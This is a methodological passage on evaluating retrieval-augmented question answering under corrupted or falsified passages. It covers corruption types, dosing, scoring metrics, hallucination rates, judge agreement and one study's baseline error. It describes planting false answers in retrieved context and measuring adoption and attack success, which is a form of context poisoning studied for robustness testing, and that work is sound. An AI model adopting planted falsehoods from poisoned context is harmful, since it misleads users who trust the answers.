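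In *RAGSTRESS*, by contrast, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) had a language model turn each question of a multiple-choice exam into a short reference article that states the correct answer. All five systems they tested scored between 98.6% and 100% with clean articles. This gives a firm baseline, but real passages are rarely so easy to use.

The tester has to change the prompt for the closed-book condition, because "answer only from the context" makes no sense without a context. A difference of a few points between closed-book and clean accuracy may therefore come from the change in wording.

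The irrelevant condition should keep the same prompt and the same number and length of passages. If irrelevant and falsified passages lower accuracy by the same amount, the loss of the true evidence is enough to explain the drop. The two conditions can still differ in adoption, since a model won't get "Patriots" from a passage on photosynthesis. The tester should search the irrelevant passages for the correct answer, which may appear in them by chance.

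A zero-dose prompt should match the clean prompt byte for byte. Fasolino's software confirmed this for all 147 pairs of prompts, yet only 88.4% of the paired answers had the same wording, because the model's output was slightly random. One set had 115 correct answers and the other had 114. Random variation doesn't favor either set, so a clear difference in the number of correct answers at zero dose points to a fault in the software.

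A harmless edit is worth adding as a fifth condition. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced some answers in the passages with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. When they inspected 40 of these cases, 40% were other variants of the name that exact matching had missed. The rest suggest that editing a passage can change the model's answer without making anything in the passage false.

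### Kinds of corruption

The table applies each kind to a shortened Super Bowl passage. The question is still which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50.

| Kind | Passage | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers 24–10. The game took place at Levi's Stadium. | Denver Broncos |
| Words deleted | The AFC Denver Broncos the NFC champion Panthers 24–10. The took place Levi's Stadium. | Denver Broncos |
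| Letters scrambled | The AFC cmaphion Denver Broncos defaeetd the NFC chmapoin Crailona Pnatehrs 24–10. | Denver Broncos |
| Answer sentence removed | The game took place at Levi's Stadium. | None |
| Entity swapped, answer | The AFC champion New England Patriots defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers 24–10. | New England Patriots |
| Entity swapped, elsewhere | The AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Seattle Seahawks 24–10. | Denver Broncos |
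| Number swapped | The AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers 24–20. | Denver Broncos |
| Verb negated | The AFC champion Denver Broncos did not defeat the NFC champion Carolina Panthers. | Denver Broncos |
| Answer negated | The Denver Broncos were not the AFC champion. | None |
| Contradicting passage added | The original, plus: The New England Patriots represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. | Both teams |

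If a tester counts edits that leave the right answer in place, such as the swapped score, the system will look more robust than it is.

Negation is the easiest edit to get wrong. A program that puts "did not" in front of the main verb reverses the result of the game, but the passage still says the Broncos are AFC champions. Chen and colleagues applied rules of this sort to Natural Questions. Their rules for negation and three similar edits could handle only 67 to 86% of the sentences that contained an answer. When their program had negated every such sentence, the model still returned the original answer for 71% of questions. They conclude that models largely ignore such changes. That is probably right for most cases, but for some of the 71% the original answer may still have been correct after the edit, as it was with the negated verb in the table.

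Adding a passage makes the context longer. To keep length from affecting the comparison, the tester can add a neutral passage of about the same length to the clean condition.

### Four ways to grade a dose

The most direct measure of corruption is the share of words changed. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged questions and passages from SQuAD at rates from 10% to 100%. They deleted words, replaced them with common ones such as "the" and "of", or shuffled the letters within words. They protected the answer so that the correct response was the same at every rate, and they recorded which words each edit changed and the actual rate of corruption.

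Two parts of this design would need to change for a RAG test. Garg and Beck damaged the question along with the passage, so a model may have failed because the question was no longer clear. They also kept the answer intact, which makes it stand out more as the words around it disappear. Once only the answer remains, a model could succeed by copying it. A second series in which the answer can also be corrupted would show how much protecting it affects the results.

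Their percentages also aren't comparable across kinds of damage. For a fourth kind, they inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." and defined the rate as the length of the inserted text divided by the length of the original. At 100%, deletion removes nearly everything, while insertion doubles the length of the text and leaves every original word in place.

Testers who use several passages usually grade corruption by the share of passages they falsify. Yigit-Sert put zero, one, two or three false passages into a context of three. Chen and colleagues falsified between 25% and 100% of the passages that contained the answer. On average, 16.7 of their 100 passages contained it, so falsifying 25% of those changed about four passages, or 4% of the context. In Yigit-Sert's test, one false passage made up 33% of the context. A percentage of passages is therefore hard to interpret unless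 the report also gives the number of false passages and the number that still contain the true answer.

The plausibility of a substitute answer has no natural unit. If a question asks which team won the AFC in a given season and the answer is "Denver Broncos", then "New England Patriots" is a very plausible substitute, because the Patriots are an AFC team and lost to Denver in that season's conference final. "Chicago Bears" can't be right, because the Bears play in the NFC, and "September" is not a team at all. Longpre and colleagues made similar contrasts by replacing Saint Peter at the gates of heaven with another person or with the United Nations. In a separate test, they graded substitute names by Wikipedia page views.

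Yang and colleagues instead told a language model to write subtle, moderate and obvious versions of each falsehood. The subtle version of a false answer used the wrong option that was easiest to confuse with the right one. They note that nobody checked these labels against human judgment, so a falsehood labelled "moderate" may not read as moderate. A tester who wants a more reliable scale can ask a few people to rate the falsehoods before running the model, or grade them by a measurable quantity such as the distance between a false number and the true one.

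Position is where the corruption appears in the context. *The Last Word Often Wins* compares errors in the first, middle and last third of a chain of reasoning, and the same division works for a passage or a list of passages. But in 2,678 Wikipedia passages that contained the answer only once, Yu and colleagues found it in the first third 56% of the time and in the last third 20% of the time, so comparing early and late answer swaps also compares different passages. To isolate position, the tester should place the same false passage first, in the middle and last for every question. If the retriever sets the order, the effect of position can't be separated from that of relevance. Chen and colleagues found that falsifying the top-ranked passages changed more answers than falsifying random ones.

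### Why the doses need separate axes

A graph with "50% corruption" on its horizontal axis is ambiguous unless the axis names the quantity being measured. Changing "Denver Broncos" to "New England Patriots" in a 120-word paragraph affects about 2% of the words, but if that paragraph is the whole context, it falsifies 100% of the passages. Deleting 30% of the words may falsify none. Plausibility levels can be ranked, but the ranking doesn't define distances between them. Position isn't an amount of corruption, since a false sentence is equally false at the start or end of a context.

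The practical solution is to vary one dose at a time, hold the other three fixed and report the fixed values. Crossing all four at four levels each would make 256 conditions, or 179,200 answers for 700 questions. Fasolino's 1,911 answers took about 38 hours on a computer with 8 GB of memory, so at that speed the full design would take nearly five months. Varying one dose at a time misses interactions. For example, two false passages may do little harm when they are absurd and a lot when they are plausible. If there is time to cross only one pair of doses, share of passages and plausibility are therefore a sensible choice.

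### Logging and checking each edit

A program designed to corrupt passages may find nothing to change in some of them. Fasolino's rule for changing numbers was supposed to alter three passages at a time, but it altered all three in only 6% of cases. The log should therefore record both the requested and the actual amount of corruption, both versions of each passage, and the changed words and their position.

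The log shows that the text changed, but not whether the answer it gives did. A first check is to search the edited context for the old answer under all its names, including "Broncos" and "Denver" alone. Yu and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B, a small model they tried for rewriting passages, sometimes missed occurrences of the old answer. If any remain, a model that gives the old answer may have read it in the passage.

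People have to do the rest of the checking, at least for a sample. Longpre and colleagues had human graders highlight the answer in 80 to 100 passages of each kind. The graders picked the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of those with a swapped answer. A system that reads as well as these graders would therefore lose nine points because of the editing alone, and a tester who skipped this check would attribute the loss to the model.

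### Two early designs and what has changed since

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes an influential early test that left the evidence for the answer intact. Jia and Liang ended SQuAD paragraphs with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. In one example, from the article on Super Bowl 50, the question was about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system correctly answered "John Elway". After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

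"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" added a distracting sentence to each passage, and the average F1 score across 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of this drop comes from selection, because the paper used whichever of up to five sentences did the most harm for each question and system. With one randomly chosen sentence, the published scores average 46.6, while human accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. A check of 100 added sentences that had led a system to a wrong answer found just one that could pass for an answer to the question.

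When Jia and Liang retrained a system on such examples, its score on the test recovered from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false names, and the score dropped to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a fixed list of names. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore varies both the sentence's position and the false names. If a corruption test always plants the same name in the same place, systems trained against it can learn the same shortcut.

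The 2017 systems could only copy words from the paragraph. A current language model may have learned in training that Elway was the quarterback, so a high score on the same test today could be due to memory. The test also measures distraction rather than acceptance of false claims, because nothing in the paragraph answers the question falsely.

Longpre and colleagues supplied that false answer in 2021. They trained T5, a Google language model, on Natural Questions and then swapped the answers in its passages, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. The model returned the memorised answer up to 20% of the time and the swapped answer rarely more than half of the time. They summarized this as a memorization ratio,

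$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model gives the original 17% of the time and the substitute 47%, the ratio is 27%, and the 36% of answers that were neither have dropped out of sight.

Memorization depended heavily on whether a question's answer also appeared in the training data. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 27.1% for development questions whose answers did and 1.5% for the rest. For the first group, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

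A year later, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a system they had trained and tested with 100 passages per question, and the ratio was only 3.6%. They attribute this to training, in which the passages nearly always contained the answer, so the system learned to copy it. When training used a single passage, the answer was missing about half of the time, which encouraged the system to rely on memory. Neither 20% nor 3.6% is a reasonable forecast for today's chat models, because they aren't trained mainly on Natural Questions and because, as Jeripity Venkata found, the instruction strongly affects how often they repeat a false passage.

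### Checklist

1. Choose the scoring policy, the kind of corruption and the doses, and write them down before the first run.
2. Remove questions with outdated answers or several valid ones, or extend the answer key.
3. Run every question closed-book, and report results separately for questions the model knows and doesn't know.
4. Have a person confirm, on a sample, that the clean passages support the answers.
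5. Run the clean, closed-book, irrelevant and zero-dose conditions with the same model version and settings as the corrupted one.
6. Vary one dose at a time and state the other three.
7. Vary the false answers and, unless position is the dose, randomize where they appear.
8. Log every edit with its applied dose, and discard or relabel cases in which the edit failed.
9. Search the edited contexts for the old answer, and have people mark the answer in a sample.
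10. Set the number of questions from the smallest difference that would matter.

### How many questions to use

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the 95% interval extends on each side by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error is widest when the measured rate is 50%. At that rate it is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 percentage points, with 100 questions, and 3.7 points with 700. A measured rate of 50% therefore suggests a true rate between about 40% and 60% with 100 questions, and between about 46% and 54% with 700. Yang and colleagues used 700 questions per condition and report the same margin.

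The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 100 answers adopts the planted value, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Yang and colleagues used, gives an upper limit of 3.7% in that case, and 0.5% if none of 700 answers adopts the value.

*n* is the number of questions over which the rate is calculated, which can be much smaller than the number in the test. Yigit-Sert's override rate for GPT-4o is based on 74 questions, so its margin at 50% is 11 points. A fooled rate based on 700 questions requires about 900 test questions if the system's clean accuracy is 78%. Restricting the type of answer removes more questions. When Chen and colleagues kept only questions that their system answered correctly and whose answer was a named entity, a date or a number, they removed 70 to 80% of Natural Questions. At that rate, the 3,610 test questions of the open version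 would shrink to between roughly 720 and 1,080.

Comparing answers to the same questions across conditions measures a change in accuracy more precisely. Suppose a system starts at 78% accuracy, and 70 of its 700 answers change from right to wrong while none change the other way. Accuracy drops by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If the tester treated the conditions as two separate samples, the margin would be about 4.6 points.

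Repeating a question adds much less information than adding a new one. Fasolino ran 1,323 trials with corruption requested, but they came from only 37 distinct questions, so he computed his intervals by resampling questions rather than trials. With 37 independent questions and one answer to each, the margin of error on a measured rate of 50% would be 16 percentage points. SQuAD has a similar problem because several questions share a paragraph, and one bad edit to it can invalidate all of them. Using only one question per paragraph avoids this.

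## Scoring the answers and computing a hallucination rate

A test run produces hundreds or thousands of short answers, such as "Broncos", "The New England Patriots, not the Denver Broncos" and "Not enough information". The tester labels each one, counts the labels and divides by a total. Depending on the choice of labels and total, a tester could truthfully report a hallucination rate of 5% or 64% for the same 100 answers.

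### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives an answer one point if it is identical to a reference answer and none otherwise. Before comparing, the software normalizes both texts. SQuAD's rules put them in lower case, remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapse extra spaces. If *G* is the set of reference answers and norm is this clean-up, the score of answer *â* is

$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat a)=\max_{g\in G}\mathbf 1\left[\mathrm{norm}(\hat a)=\mathrm{norm}(g)\right]$$

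Natural Questions often lists several acceptable answers, and *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) accepts a match with any of them. The Super Bowl question lists only "Denver Broncos", so "the Denver Broncos!" passes and "Broncos" fails. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes that exact match rejects correct answers with extra words.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *o* be the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common. A repeated word counts as often as it occurs in whichever text has fewer of it. Precision *P* is the shared part of the answer, recall *R* is the shared part of the reference, and F1 combines them:

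$$P=\frac{o}{|\hat a|},\qquad R=\frac{o}{|g|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is zero when the texts share no words. When there are several references, the best score counts.

| Answer, scored against "Denver Broncos" | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver Broncos | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | yes |
| Not the Denver Broncos | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 | no |
| Broncos | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | yes |
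| Denver Nuggets (a basketball team) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | no |
| According to the passage provided, the Denver Broncos represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50. | 2/12 | 2/2 | 0.29 | yes |

The last answer has twelve words after articles are removed. It is correct and complete, but it scores lower than the answer that names a basketball team. F1 made sense for systems that copied a span from the paragraph, but a chat model tends to reply in sentences. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 18.7% on F1 for a set of questions about long conversations with one answering prompt and 52.9% with another that asked for terse answers, and the difference came from wordiness.

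Corruption can also change how wordy answers are. A model may explain a contradiction at length before giving the right answer, which lowers its F1. One remedy is to put all answers through the same simplification step before scoring them, as *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) does.

F1 also gives partial credit to false answers that share words with the true one. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives the example of a composer born on 2 June 1943. The answer "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67, the same as "Broncos" above. In a test that swaps one number in a date, a model would get two thirds of a point for answering with the planted date.

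*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared exact match and F1 scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from four reading datasets, which did not include SQuAD or Natural Questions. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 raised the F1 correlation only to 0.45. A language model used as a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85, though it did less well on answers such as job titles. The annotators also discarded 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong.

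The judge often did best when it saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the passage. In a corruption test, there is another reason to withhold the passage when scoring correctness, because a judge that reads the falsified paragraph may well mark the wrong answer, "Patriots", as correct.

### Denials, hedges and quoted falsehoods

Many testers search the answer for the reference string. This works when the answer is a long sentence, but it fails when the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model writes "The New England Patriots, not the Denver Broncos". Fasolino met the same problem with "Madrid, not Paris" and replaced the search with a stricter rule. The program first checks whether the answer abstains. For a yes-or-no question, it then determines whether the answer is yes or no. For any other question, it accepts the keyword only if it is not negated.

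The reverse error affects adoption, because an answer can contain the planted name but reject it, as in "The passage has the Patriots, but it was the Broncos". *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a different study from RAGSTRESS, counts an answer as misled only if it matches the planted answer and not the correct one. This rule correctly excludes the rejection, but it also excludes "The New England Patriots, not the Denver Broncos", which clearly adopts the planted answer, so it can undercount adoption.

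Some answers repeat the planted value while abstaining: "The context names the New England Patriots, but there is not enough information to confirm this." A user who reads this has still seen the false name. In Fasolino's main experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to commit, so a tester who counts them all as abstentions cuts the adoption count by more than half. It is safer to record both whether each answer mentions the planted value and which answer, if any, it commits to.

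A planted negation is even harder to score, because it introduces no new name or number to search for. Fasolino's program searches for an explicit "not" or "never" and misses answers that repeat the negation in other words, so the measured adoption rate for negations is a lower bound.

Abstention also needs a definition. Fasolino detects it by matching seven phrases, including "cannot determine" and "unclear". A fixed list will miss some refusals and, as in FaithEval, can mislabel some ordinary answers as refusals. A language model can do the labelling instead. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of language-model judges agreed on abstention in 92.3% of cases on average and on correctness in 89.4%. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a person should still check a sample.

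Zhou and colleagues checked 450 answers by hand, 150 for each label that their matching program assigns. People agreed with the program on 94.2% of them. Of the 26 errors, 12 involved another name or format for the same thing, 7 involved hedged answers, and 5 involved answers that mentioned several entities. The label "matches neither" was the least reliable, since 15 of the 150 answers with that label actually gave the correct or the planted answer.

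### The rates and their denominators

| Rate | Answers counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled rate | no longer correct after corruption | questions answered correctly with clean context |
| Parametric override rate | not correct with the context | questions answered correctly closed-book |
| Misleading rate | planted answer given, correct one absent | questions answered correctly closed-book |
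| Adoption rate | planted value repeated | questions with a planted value in the context |
| Abstention rate | no answer given | all questions |
| Attack success rate | attacker's chosen answer given | all targeted questions |

The parametric override rate comes from Yigit-Sert, and the misleading rate from Zhou and colleagues. In symbols, let *C* be the set of questions answered correctly with clean context, *K* the set answered correctly closed-book, and *r(q)* equal 1 if the answer to question *q* is correct with the corrupted context and 0 if not. Then

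$$\text{fooled}=\frac{|\{q\in C: r(q)=0\}|}{|C|},\qquad \text{override}=\frac{|\{q\in K: r(q)=0\}|}{|K|}$$

Both formulas treat an abstention as a failure. A system that replies "Not enough information" to every falsified passage has a fooled rate of 100% and an adoption rate of zero. It behaved well if its policy was to report conflicts or abstain. A fooled rate should therefore be reported with how many of the lost answers became abstentions and how many became false answers.

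The two sets can contain different questions. In Fasolino's experiment, the model answered eight questions correctly closed-book but not with clean passages, because retrieval had missed the evidence. Those questions are in *K* but not in *C*, and they raise the override rate even though nobody tampered with the passages. Yigit-Sert's clean passages had the same effect, so an override rate under corruption means little unless the clean rate is reported with it.

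Adoption and attack success differ when the false text must first be retrieved by a search. For the planted page that reached the context for half of the questions, the adoption rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 30%. Adoption is the better measure of the model, and attack success of the whole system. When the tester edits passages after retrieval and every edit works, the two rates are usually the same.

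### Judging whether the context supports an answer

None of these rates measures whether the passages support the answer. To measure that, a judge, either a person or a program, has to compare the answer with the passages exactly as the model saw them, including any falsehoods. If the answer is only a name, it first has to be rewritten as a full statement, such as "The New England Patriots represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50."

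An answer can be supported by the retrieved documents and still be wrong, even when nobody has falsified them. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, answers from Google's Gemini scored 0.77 for groundedness, meaning support by the documents, and 0.43 for accuracy. Giving the model the right documents raised accuracy to 0.58, while groundedness barely changed, at 0.78.

Testers use entailment models, language models or people to judge answers. An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. It takes little compute and gives the same result each time. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) compared an entailment model and four other programs with human judges. The best was a small model trained to rank search results, whose correlation with the human judges was 84.1 on a scale of 100, against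 78.7 for GPT-4 and 88.6 between humans. A ranking model looks like a risky choice for falsified passages, because it is trained to score relevance, and a paragraph that names the Patriots is still highly relevant to a statement about the Broncos.

A trained detector's score also depends on where the test cases come from. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark built partly from Natural Questions, in which people labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. A finetuned detector scored 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 66 to 69% on ones that arose naturally. This score is also called F1, but here it combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. A plain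 language-model judge was competitive with the specialised detectors. A tester who validates a judge only on hallucinations produced on request will probably overestimate its accuracy.

Several recent studies compared language-model judges with people on ordinary output. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had assessors at the US standards institute NIST grade whether cited passages supported sentences in RAG answers. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used news summaries, which are less similar to question answering. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) covers claims made by AI search tools, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) covers an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy.

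| Study | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% on a three-level scale |
| Atasoy and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86–89%, yes or no |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | several | 80–90% with the annotator who agreed less |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | GPT-5.4 | kappa 0.40 for support, 0.14 for correctness |

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that two judges would reach by handing out their labels at random in the same proportions, then

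$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Thakur and colleagues' published label counts give a *p*ₑ of about 0.34, so their 56% agreement corresponds to a modest kappa of roughly (0.56 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.33. GPT-4o also found no support for 18% of the sentences, while people found none for 35%, so the choice of judge alone could roughly halve or double an unsupported rate.

It is unclear whether the human labels were better than the models'. Another person who re-judged 537 sampled pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). In the study of summaries, two people reviewed cases in which both models contradicted the published label, and they sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. However, they had seen the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. The 72% agreement that Thakur and colleagues found may be inflated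 for a similar reason, because their assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own.

An average score close to the human average is weak evidence that an automatic judge is reliable. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, people gave the answers a mean support score of 1.63 out of 2 and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67, but they often disagreed on individual answers (kappa = 0.40). *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports low agreement among its automatic judges and does not treat their labels as ground truth.

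An imperfect judge distorts small rates most. Suppose a judge flags a share *s* of the unsupported answers and correctly clears a share *t* of the supported ones. If the true unsupported rate is *u*, the judge reports

$$u'=s\,u+(1-t)(1-u)$$

With *s* and *t* both at 90%, a true rate of 10% is reported as 18% and a true rate of 25% as 30%, so a 15-point rise appears as 12 points. A tester who estimates *s* and *t* from a human-labelled sample can solve the equation for *u*. The sample should include corrupted conditions, because a judge with stored knowledge that the Broncos played in the game may be less likely to mark "Patriots" as supported.

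### Completeness, citations and tone

To measure grounding, Lee, Joo and colleagues split answers and passages into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Napoleon is a French general" contains two. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the context contains, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. A response with the right name and three invented details gets full marks for answer accuracy but has low precision. They found that high answer accuracy did not guarantee good grounding by this measure.

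*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for long answers. Language models, in some settings corrected by NIST assessors, list the facts that a good answer could contain, called "nuggets", and mark the essential ones as vital. Strict vital recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer conveys in full. One sample answer about sport and society conveyed one of three vital nuggets in full and the other two in part, so its strict vital recall was one third. The track also counts how many subtopics of the question an answer covers.

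Two separate scores, weighted precision and weighted recall, measure the citations. A cited passage gets 1 point if it fully supports its sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. For example, an answer might have three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partly supporting citation and one with no citation. Its weighted precision is the 1.5 points divided by the two citations, or 0.75, and its weighted recall is the 1.5 points divided by the three sentences, or 0.5.

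When using either method in a corruption test, the tester should also list the planted facts and count how many appear in each answer. An answer that contains every vital nugget plus a planted falsehood still gets full recall, and a statement that repeats a falsified passage gets full credit for citing it.

Tone matters because readers may act on a wrong answer that sounds confident. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive) and defined confidence inflation as the mean score under corruption minus the mean score with clean context. The two means cover different questions, and the author assigned the scores, so the measure is better treated as a supplement than as a main result.

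### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a tester asks a system 100 questions, once with half of the passages falsified and once with all of them. The tester gives each answer one label. "Adopted" means the system gave the planted value as its answer, and "invented" means it gave a false answer found in none of the passages.

| Label | Half of the passages false | All of the passages false |
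|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 20 |
| Adopted | 25 | 30 |
| Invented | 10 | 5 |
| Abstained | 15 | 45 |

Whether hallucination rose, fell or stayed the same depends on the rate.

| Rate | Half false | All false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, of all questions | 35/100 = 35% | 35/100 = 35% |
| False answers, of committed answers | 35/85 = 41% | 35/55 = 64% |
| Invented answers, of all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 5/100 = 5% |
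| Unsupported answers, of all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 25/100 = 25% |

The unsupported rate depends on where we assume the correct answers come from. At half corruption, the remaining genuine passages support the 50 correct answers, so only the invented answers are unsupported. At full corruption, no passage gives the true answer. If the 20 correct answers come from memory, they are unsupported too, and adding the 5 invented answers brings the count to 25. If the model worked some of them out from clues left in the passages, the rate lies between 5% and 25%. Closed-book results can narrow that range.

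Each rate suits a different reader. A search engine operator who wants to know how many false statements go out per 100 questions needs the 35% rate, which did not change. A user who has received an answer needs the 64% rate, because abstentions are irrelevant to that user. The invented rate helps find errors that the planted text does not explain, but it is badly misleading by itself, because a vendor could use it to claim that hallucinations halved when the corruption doubled. An early overlap-based measure of Fasolino's fell similarly with corruption because it counted abstentions as supported. The unsupported rate matters most where the documents are the authority, and there the 20 correct answers count against the system.

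Computing the fooled rate requires a run with clean passages. Suppose the system answered 80 questions correctly in that run, including all those it still got right with corrupted passages. The fooled rate is then 30/80, or 38%, at half corruption and 60/80, or 75%, at full corruption. This rate measures lost usefulness well but doesn't distinguish false answers from refusals.

A report should therefore print the four counts for every dose, including the clean and zero-dose conditions, because readers can work out most of the other rates from them. It should also give false answers as a share of all questions and as a share of committed answers, the fooled rate with its base, and closed-book accuracy. If the scoring policy is to follow the context, the report should include the unsupported rate and the judge's measured error. Rates among committed answers need their own margins of error.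 In the example, the base shrinks from 85 to 55 answers, and the margin grows from about 10 points to about 13.

### How much the wording of the prompt changes the score

Some prompt changes alter the policy on which source the model should trust, and these move the rates a lot. Zhou and colleagues gave 15 systems the same falsified passages under two instructions. One made the documents the main source of truth even where they seemed mistaken, and the other let the model's own knowledge override them. On three question sets, the misleading rate was on average 10.9 to 13.5 points higher under the instruction that favoured the documents. For GPT-5.6 on one set, it was about 20% under that instruction and 8% under the other. Misleading rates from different studies are therefore hardly comparable if the instructions differ.

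Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. Two paraphrases of each instruction, tested on two models and 300 questions, changed each misleading rate by less than two points. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the wording of the judge's prompt had little effect.

However, a model's average accuracy can stay stable across prompts while many of its answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Hallucinations* using ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different answers. On a medical multiple-choice test, they changed only the order of the options. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both stayed near 35% accuracy, with a standard deviation under half a percentage point, but the Llama 2 model changed its choice on 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model on 31%. Adding prompts can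 raise ambiguity but never lower it, so figures are comparable only for the same number of prompts. The experiments covered multiple-choice questions, and free-form answers may behave differently.

Sensitivity to wording matters more for a fooled rate than for plain accuracy, because a fooled rate follows individual questions across runs. If the model gets a question right under one wording and wrong under another, whether the question enters the base depends on luck. Some of those lucky answers will turn wrong in the corrupted run regardless of what the passages contain. Restricting the base to questions that the model answers correctly under several wordings reduces the problem, but leaves a smaller and easier set.

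Retrieval can also make answers unstable. When Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased questions for a system that searched Wikipedia with BM25, the search often returned different documents, and the questions with inconsistent answers were the ones whose documents varied most. To measure how wording affects the model itself, a tester should save the retrieved passages once and reuse them for every version of the prompt. Running three or more versions of the same instruction at every dose is enough to report a mean and range for each rate, along with the share of questions whose label changed.

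## One study's faulty measurement and its correction

Fasolino published a first version of *In RAG We Trust?*, found that its baseline was wrong, and replaced the measurement in September 2026. The error was in one line of arithmetic, and any program that corrupts passages could contain the same error.

The study uses FEVER rather than SQuAD or Natural Questions. Its collection holds 19,597 evidence sentences from FEVER and ten passages that Fasolino wrote, so a passage here is usually a single sentence. The retriever puts three passages into the context. The model is a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which stores each parameter in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen so that it fits on an ordinary laptop.

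The question list has 49 entries but 37 different questions. One rule corrupts the passages by swapping names, another by swapping numbers and a third by inserting a negation. Pairing each entry with each rule gives 147 cases. The corrected experiment ran each case once under each of four uncorrupted conditions and three times at each of three doses, for a total of 4 × 147 + 3 × 3 × 147 = 1,911 answers.

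### A clean baseline with a corrupted passage in it

The first version was meant to compare zero, one, two and three corrupted passages. From the number of passages *k* and the requested share *p*, the program calculated how many to corrupt:

$$m=\max(1,\lfloor kp\rfloor)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The minimum of 1 presumably kept a small share from rounding down to nothing, but it also applies when the requested share is zero. With three passages, the formula gives:

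| Requested share *p* | *kp*, rounded down | Passages corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The baseline labelled clean therefore had one corrupted passage out of three, and no value of *p* could have produced an uncorrupted context. The formula also fails if someone enters two thirds as 0.66, because *kp* is then 1.98 and the program corrupts one passage instead of two. Rounding *kp* to the nearest whole number, with no minimum, avoids both problems.

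The error was noticeable because nearly all the changed answers got worse. At supposedly zero corruption, 14 answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. Some changes are normal, because most language models choose each next word by a weighted random draw unless a setting called temperature is zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. But if each of the 15 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 1,000 experiments. The actual probability is higher because several answers came from the same question, but the split still needed an explanation.

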